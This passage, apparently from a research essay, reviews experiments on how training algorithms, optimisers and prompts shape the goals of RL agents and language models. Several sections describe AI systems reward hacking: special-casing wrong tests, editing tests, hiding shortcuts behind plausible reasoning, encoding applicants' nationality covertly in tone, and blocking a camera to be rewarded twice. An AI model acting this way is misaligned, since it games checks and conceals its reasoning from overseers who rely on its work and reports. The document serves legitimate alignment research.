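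The coin had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. When the team put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably.

In another test, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The reward had favoured neither colour nor shape, but the agents chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had mostly learned to pursue the colour.

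Langosco and colleagues argue that when a correlate fits the training this well, the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm mostly determine whether the agent learns to pursue it. They expect agents to prefer correlates that are simple to detect or that occur more often than the reward itself. This is plausible, but all their agents used PPO, so the experiments can't show how much of the bias comes from the algorithm. The preference for yellow might come entirely from how the network processes images.

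One of their results concerns two kinds of learning within a single agent. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. In this agent, both used the same image-processing layers. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When the team made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it all 114 times.

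The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, from the same episodes and rewards. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases. But they also have different jobs. Moving right is nearly always a good action in these levels, so the actor needs to learn little else, whereas the critic has to estimate how close the reward is, and the wall is a good guide to that. The result shows that what a component learns can depend on what it has to predict, even when the experience is identical.

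### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two training objectives in their maze experiments, in which the mouse often kept running to the corner where the cheese usually was. The standard method, domain randomisation, trains the agent to maximise its average return over mazes drawn from a fixed mixture. The alternative trains the agent to minimise its worst regret, where regret is the best possible return in a maze minus the return the agent gets.

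If the cheese is almost always in the corner, training on a fixed mixture of mazes may never correct an agent that always goes there. But an adversary, a second program that chooses the mazes, can pick only those with the cheese elsewhere. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, the agent's regret is then close to 1, which gives training a strong signal to correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a given tolerance of the minimum is also within that tolerance of the best return on any mixture of the same mazes.

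Real adversaries are less powerful. One method in the study keeps a list of 4,096 high-regret mazes and trains the agent on those. Another also makes small random changes to the mazes on its list. In the corner task, these methods needed far fewer mazes with the cheese outside the corner than domain randomisation did. Without any such mazes, a method could succeed only if its random changes could move the cheese.

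The team also tried an adversary that chose mazes where the agent's return was low, even when no better return was possible. For most mixtures, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the mazes on the adversary's list, and the trained agents did poorly everywhere.

The different objectives in the study affected the agents' goals only through the choice of mazes. All the methods updated the same kind of network with PPO, but the regret-based ones usually gave it many more mazes in which going to the corner failed. The study is therefore good evidence that experience affects an agent's goal, but it provides little evidence about credit assignment within the agent.

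### Selecting among whole learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) kept the reward the same and added a second layer of learning. In their simplest reward task, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
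|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | –1 | –0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. Always defecting therefore averages –0.5, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The team trained agents with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0, so each choice got credit only for its immediate reward. As expected, these agents learned to defect.

The team then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although neither the rewards nor the REINFORCE updates had changed.

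When selection takes place, a learner that has been cooperating for a while gets 0, while an established defector gets –0.5. Selection therefore favours the cooperators, even though REINFORCE pushes each learner towards defecting. Byrnes's reply about raspberries and blueberries contains the same distinction, with copying whole policies and strengthening parts of a policy leading to opposite predictions.

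A simulated news service gave a similar result. The recommender had to predict which articles users would click on, but its recommendations also changed their interests and affected who kept using the service. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed the users faster and more. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation extremely crude, and the extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded about 60%.

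Even without a population, the algorithm could matter. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the agent started with an invented memory of a bad defection and as though it had just cooperated. Otherwise it always learned to defect. In the runs where it mostly cooperated, its occasional random defections earned 0.5, so defecting came to look better. It then defected several times in a row, earned –0.5 each time and went back to cooperating.

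These experiments show that an algorithm can change which opportunities for reward a learner exploits, but they don't show a difference between backpropagation and a local rule. The policy in the cooperation task has one adjustable number, and for a single unit like this, REINFORCE is the same as Williams's local rule. An agent this simple also can't pursue cooperation by a new route, so its tendency to cooperate is a disposition rather than a value.

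### The same gradient, different steps

Backpropagation calculates a gradient, but another algorithm, the optimiser, determines how far each weight moves. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimiser affects what kind of solution a network finds as well as how quickly. They describe changing the optimiser as changing credit assignment, because it changes which weights an error is attributed to.

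One study compared three optimisers on a small network that learned three versions of a digit-recognition task one after another. Plain gradient descent and AdamW adjust each weight separately, while Shampoo partly accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient for another. The networks started with the same weights, and the researchers tuned each optimiser's settings. The network trained with Shampoo retained its performance on the earlier tasks best, and its internal activity varied along fewer dimensions than that of the other two.

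In a related test, a network learned to recognise the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimiser designed to produce networks in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's size, so small weights hardly move. A small calculation shows how this could affect which correlates gain influence. Suppose the red cup and the parent's voice always occur together before juice worth 1, and the cup's weight starts at 0.1 and the voice's at 0.2. Each optimiser takes small steps until the two weights add up to 1.

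| Update for each weight | Cup's final weight | Voice's final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times the weight | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gradient times the weight squared | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Every row has the same rewards, experience and starting weights, and uses backpropagation to calculate the gradient. Yet depending on the row, the voice alone could have slightly more pull than the cup alone or about five times as much.

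Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network's architecture could produce the same effects, so the boundary between a learning rule and an architecture isn't sharp. But they argue that changing the optimiser can be easier, especially for a large pretrained model whose architecture is fixed. Their experiments only illustrate the argument of a position paper. The networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, and the team didn't test for goals.

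If optimisers matter this much, "trained by backpropagation" doesn't fully describe how a network assigns credit. Two networks trained by backpropagation with different optimisers might differ more from each other than either does from a network trained with a local rule.

### What each comparison held equal

| Study | Held equal | Varied | Difference in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | Rewards, world, amount of exploration | Whether the target uses the best next action or the actual one | Route along the edge or further away, unless exploration fades out while the agents are still learning |
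| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Reward, network, PPO | How often the coin was away from the end in training | Running to the end or to the coin |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Reward, network, PPO updates | How the trainer chose the mazes | Going to the corner or to the cheese |
| Krueger and colleagues, cooperation task | Rewards, policy, REINFORCE updates | Whether whole learners were also selected | Defecting or often cooperating |
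| Pascanu and colleagues | Data, network, starting weights, backpropagation | Optimiser | Forgetting and internal activity, with no test of goals |

The two studies that separated correlates of reward didn't vary the learning algorithm. None of the five studies compared backpropagation with a local rule. Guan and colleagues' submarine agents became unusually cautious about oxygen, but the study changed the architecture along with the learning rule. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues tested accuracy rather than goals.

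### A direct test of the learning rule

A direct test could use the same kind of maze. During training, the cheese would always be on a dish in the top left corner, so an agent could learn to pursue the cheese, the dish or the corner without losing any reward.

The experimenter would train pairs of initially identical networks, one by backpropagation and the other by a local rule. Feedback alignment would be a convenient choice, because it works in the same network and differs from backpropagation only in the weights that carry errors backwards. A three-factor rule with an eligibility trace would be closer to what dopamine seems to do. For backpropagation, the experimenter should try several optimisers and step sizes. If switching from Adam to plain gradient descent changed the agents' goals as much as switching to feedback alignment did, the contrast between brains and backpropagation would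 matter less than it seems to.

Each comparison needs two versions. In one, both networks learn from the same recorded episodes, with a correction because neither network chose the actions in them. In the other, each network learns from its own actions. If the goals differed only in the second version, the learning rule would be shaping the goals by changing how the agent acted during training.

Training should stop when both agents reach the cheese equally often, even if one needs many more updates. Otherwise, an undertrained agent might appear to have a different goal. After training, the experimenter would switch off learning and put the cheese, the dish and the empty corner in different places. Blocking the usual corridors would help distinguish a goal from a habit.

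Agents trained by the same rule can differ by chance, so comparing two rules requires many agents. If 60% of agents trained by one rule went to the corner and 40% of those trained by the other did, the experimenter would need about 95 agents of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is feasible in small mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one graphics processor to train an agent by domain randomisation in the corner task, so 190 such runs would take about 130 hours, though a local rule might well be slower.

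These agents couldn't show whether they valued reward itself, because they can't perceive how much reward they are getting. The experimenter could add a meter to the maze to display the latest reward, and later offer the agents a choice between the cheese and a switch that only raises the meter's reading. Before the test, the agents would need some unrewarded experience with the switch to learn what it does.

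After the tests, the experimenter could switch learning back on and move the cheese away from the corner in 1% of the mazes, then in 10%. Two learning rules might produce the same goal at first but require different numbers of corrections to change it.

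## Which reasoning does reward strengthen in language models?

An experimenter can only guess a maze agent's thoughts from its movements, but many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can therefore vary the reasoning while keeping the rewarded answers the same.

A policy gradient treats each token of written reasoning as an action too. Backpropagation gave no credit to the idle tune in the child's head, but if a language model wrote such a tune down before a rewarded answer, the tune would get credit, as the child's singing did.

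A model's written reasoning may not show all the computation that reward strengthens. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes "implicit" reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut but writes a plausible explanation that hides it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in a prompt without a matching increase in how often they mention doing so. Experiments that vary the text therefore test only the reasoning that the model writes down.

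### Honest answers after suspicious thoughts

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong. One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test passed only if the answer for 10, 20 and 0 was 20. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one. The team counted this as a hack.

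The team first told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing its solution, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time. They generated ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked them with another language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples by supervised fine-tuning, which makes every token in an example more probable. One version of the training data kept the instruction to pass the tests, and another left it out.

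The model trained with the instruction hacked less than before on new problems of the same kind. The model trained without the instruction hacked significantly more, although every answer it had learned from was honest. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained in the standard way on only hacks. One commenter thought this last comparison was misleading, because the standard training kept the instruction to hack, which could teach a model to hack only on request.

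The reasoning in the examples probably explains the increase. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to pass the incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct function.

A small calculation shows why leaving out the instruction matters. Suppose a thought appears in a fraction $q$ of the examples, and the model currently has that thought with probability $p$. As with the child's singing, the derivative of the log probability with respect to the thought's score is $1-p$ when the thought appears and $-p$ when it doesn't. The average change is therefore proportional to

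$$q(1-p) + (1-q)(-p) = q - p$$

For the intention to pass the tests, $q$ is 0.32. If the instruction is still there, the model already produces this thought about as often as it appears in the examples, so the average change is close to zero. If the model produces it only 10% of the time without the instruction, the average change is +0.22, and training makes the thought more common until it appears as often as in the examples.

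The same arithmetic fits the results for other models. When the team trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples without the instruction, hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. If a model already intends to pass the tests 60% of the time, the change is $0.32 - 0.60 = -0.28$. In every model, leaving out the instruction still led to more hacking than keeping it.

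Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, sees the result as support for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter replied that it supports only the narrower claim that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common. In the commenter's view, training on an answer need not strengthen the computation that produced it, because the gradient update makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same words, and that change could involve a different computation. The team didn't train a model on the answers alone, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning caused the result.

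Ordinary reinforcement learning might well have had the opposite effect. Suppose a model thinks about special-casing 10% of the time, hacks in 40% of those cases and never hacks otherwise. Honest answers earn a reward of 1 and hacks earn 0, so answers that follow the thought earn 0.6 on average and the rest earn 1. A policy gradient would change the thought's score by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (0.6 - 1) = -0.036$ on average, making the thought rarer. In the experiment, the filter removed the hacks that such thoughts had led to, so training did not penalise the thoughts. A reader in the Alignment Forum discussion similarly noted that the team filtered out hacks during training but not during testing. Azarbal and colleagues think the effect in the experiment is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

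### An instruction that takes the credit

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect in reverse. The trainer adds an instruction asking for an unwanted trait, trains the model on examples of that trait, and then removes the instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers in Spanish and entirely in capitals. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated conversations. When the team added "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding an instruction about capitals instead reduced the capitals but not the Spanish. The training answers were the same in every case.

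The Spanish and the capitals always appeared together, like the red cup and the parent's voice. Without an instruction, the model almost never answers an English question in Spanish, so $q - p$ is close to 1. With the instruction, Spanish is already likely and $q - p$ is close to 0, but the capitals are as unlikely as before. This is much like blocking. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

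To test this, they taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction to use capitals.

The method also works for broader dispositions. Models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general, for example by expressing hostility towards people. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the general malice, though the model still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code made no difference. But certain later instructions about writing code could still bring out the malice.

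Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a case in which two cues go together in training but not in testing. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 0, 1 or 2. The team reversed this pattern in the test data, so a model that relied on the mention of ambiance would do badly. Training with an instruction to score ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. The instruction changed which cue the model learned to use, even though the training reviews and their scores stayed the same.

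In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for such code, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without that instruction.

Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected the model better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In the Qwen-2 test, none of the instructions produced any hacking before training, but they still reduced hacking afterwards. The $q - p$ calculation can't explain this unless the model learned to follow the instruction early in training.

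Both teams used only supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, using arithmetic puzzles in which a model could cheat by editing the test. Two Qwen models exploited this loophole nearly 100% of the time when an instruction pointed to it. The hacking almost disappeared once the researchers removed the instruction. In shard theory's terms, the training had produced a disposition activated by a particular context.

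*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that another approach, training a model on synthetic documents meant to give it certain beliefs, doesn't protect it from the broader misalignment that can result from learning to hack.

### Shortening the span of credit

Written reasoning can also prepare for a later step, and trainers can limit how much credit that preparation receives. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The model earned a reward for each test its code passed.

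Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with both rewards. The model learned to write easy tests and earned a high total reward, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its myopic part credits each step only with that step's own reward, like a policy gradient with a discount factor of 0. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it wrote better code. The reward for any given behaviour was the same under both methods, and the team ran each ten times. Models trained by both methods tried writing easy tests, so the difference wasn't due to a failure to discover that strategy.

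The approval part is an extra reward for steps that an overseer expects to be useful later. Suppose easy and thorough tests are equally valid and both earn a reward of 1, and the code then passes 90% of the tests if they are easy but 50% if they are thorough.

| Method | Credit for writing easy tests | Credit for writing thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.9 | 1.5 |
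| Short span, same rewards | 1 | 1 |
| Short span, overseer adds 0.3 for thorough tests | 1 | 1.3 |
| Short span, approval equals the expected later reward | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The shorter span removes the incentive to write easy tests, but only the overseer's approval creates an incentive to write thorough ones. If that approval depends on actual results, the incentive to write easy tests returns.

In a second task from Farquhar and colleagues, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.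 With MONA it didn't, but the hidden signal returned when the approval reward for the rewritten version came from the result of a frozen model's later decision, even though the span of credit was still short.

They could vary the two parts separately in a small grid world, where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could earn the reward twice. With accurate approval, an agent with a short horizon pushed in one box as intended, while an agent with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

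So the span of credit can change which strategy a model learns from the same rewards. But changing the span also changes the objective, because ordinary reinforcement learning optimises total reward, while MONA optimises the reward at each step.

### Learning without backpropagation

Evolution strategies don't use backpropagation at all. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, repeatedly made 30 copies of a language model, added small random changes to every weight in each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then updated the original model's weights $\theta$:

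$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the set of random changes in copy $n$, $Z_n$ measures how far that copy's score was above or below average, and $N$ is 30. The update to each weight depends only on that weight's own random changes and the copies' overall scores. This is similar to Williams's local rule, with random changes to the weights instead of random firing.

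The team got better results on the puzzle Countdown than with PPO or GRPO, even though, by the earlier arithmetic, noise should be a serious problem with billions of weights. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
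|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of scored training examples. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies on every model, so the tuning probably didn't favour evolution strategies. They suggest that so few copies of the model may be enough because fine-tuning needs to change a large model in relatively few directions.

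Their second experiment, which is more relevant to dispositions, rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, such as "Red" when asked for a primary colour, whether or not the answers were right. Without a strong enough penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, GRPO sometimes trained it to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did so in the reported runs, even though they had no such penalty. The average rewards were similar, at 0.89 and 0.92 for two settings of evolution strategies and 0.87 for both GRPO settings where the symbols appeared. The team ran each setting only four times.

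Evolution strategies may avoid the symbols because they score a model together with slightly altered copies of it. Suppose the symbols earn a reward of 1 for the exact model but nothing for half of its altered copies, while ordinary words earn 0.9 for every copy. Evolution strategies would favour the words, which average 0.9 across the copies against 0.5 for the symbols. GRPO would favour the symbols because it scores only the exact model, for which they earn 1 against 0.9. SARSA kept away from the cliff for a similar reason. Qiu and colleagues propose much the same explanation but haven't tested it directly.

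If they are right, the two methods also have slightly different objectives. The models learned from different answers too, because the altered copies always gave their most probable answer, while GRPO sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

Later papers disagree about the side effects of evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for relying mostly on one dataset and not thoroughly examining what the models lost during continued training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models mostly keep their other abilities under suitable settings, and attributes the earlier losses to overfitting. It also found that models trained with evolution strategies were more likely than GRPO-trained ones to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. GRPO seems to have concentrated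 on fewer kinds of solution.

### The same preferences, different opinions

Algorithms can also affect the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They call these stances values, although a model may express a stance in a conversation without pursuing anything.

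Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations changed the answers quickly. On immigration, one dataset raised Llama-3-3B's average probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38. Another barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

The team then trained models on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. PPO used a reward function learned from the pairs, while DPO and SIMPO directly made the preferred answer more likely than the other. To create a clear contrast, the team wrote an artificial dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with a supportive answer, marked as preferred, and an opposed one. They also used UltraFeedback, a standard dataset in which the two answers usually take similar positions. The table shows the change in the average probability of a supportive answer.

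| Method | Artificial pairs, immigration | UltraFeedback, immigration | UltraFeedback, climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| SIMPO | +0.15 | +0.18 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback changes as minimal, but an increase of 0.27 seems substantial. DPO produced the largest increase with the artificial pairs and the smallest with UltraFeedback, so no method changed opinions the most on both datasets.

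All three methods used the same preference data but had different objectives. PPO included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and when the team weakened that penalty, the opinions changed more. PPO also learns from answers the model writes itself, so it can't reinforce an opinion the model never expresses. SIMPO largely stops changing the model once it favours the preferred answer by a set margin. These differences could explain the results even though all three methods use backpropagation to divide credit among the weights.

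### Why a brain might learn something else

The perfect-labels and inoculation experiments show that gradients can strengthen different reasoning or habits even when the answers are equally good or identical. The strengthening depends on what the model already predicted in that context. But none of these experiments compares backpropagation with a local rule that a brain might use. Evolution strategies come closest, but they test 30 altered copies of the model on the same question, which a brain can't do.

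Time would matter much more with a three-factor rule. Suppose a programmer thinks of cheating, rejects the idea, and gets praise for honest code 30 seconds later. An eligibility trace that halves every second would have shrunk to about a billionth of its original size, so the praise would hardly strengthen the thought. GRPO with a single final reward would give the thought as much credit as the code. On Byrnes's account, the delay wouldn't matter if the programmer still had cheating in mind when the praise came.

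Most human thoughts are also silent, so they aren't actions in the way written tokens are. Like the child's tune, an idea the programmer had rejected could still gain strength under a rule that credits whatever was recently active. An instruction could change what the language models expected because they had learned from a huge amount of text before these experiments, whereas a young child or a rat would need some other cue.

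A more direct test would train two copies of a small language model on the same reasoning and answers, one with backpropagation and one with feedback alignment, until both fit the examples equally well. If the instruction to hack changed later behaviour equally under both rules, the effect would probably not depend on exact gradients. Testing the effect of delay would require a learning rule with a decaying trace, and examples in which the thought of cheating comes either early in the reasoning or just before the answer.
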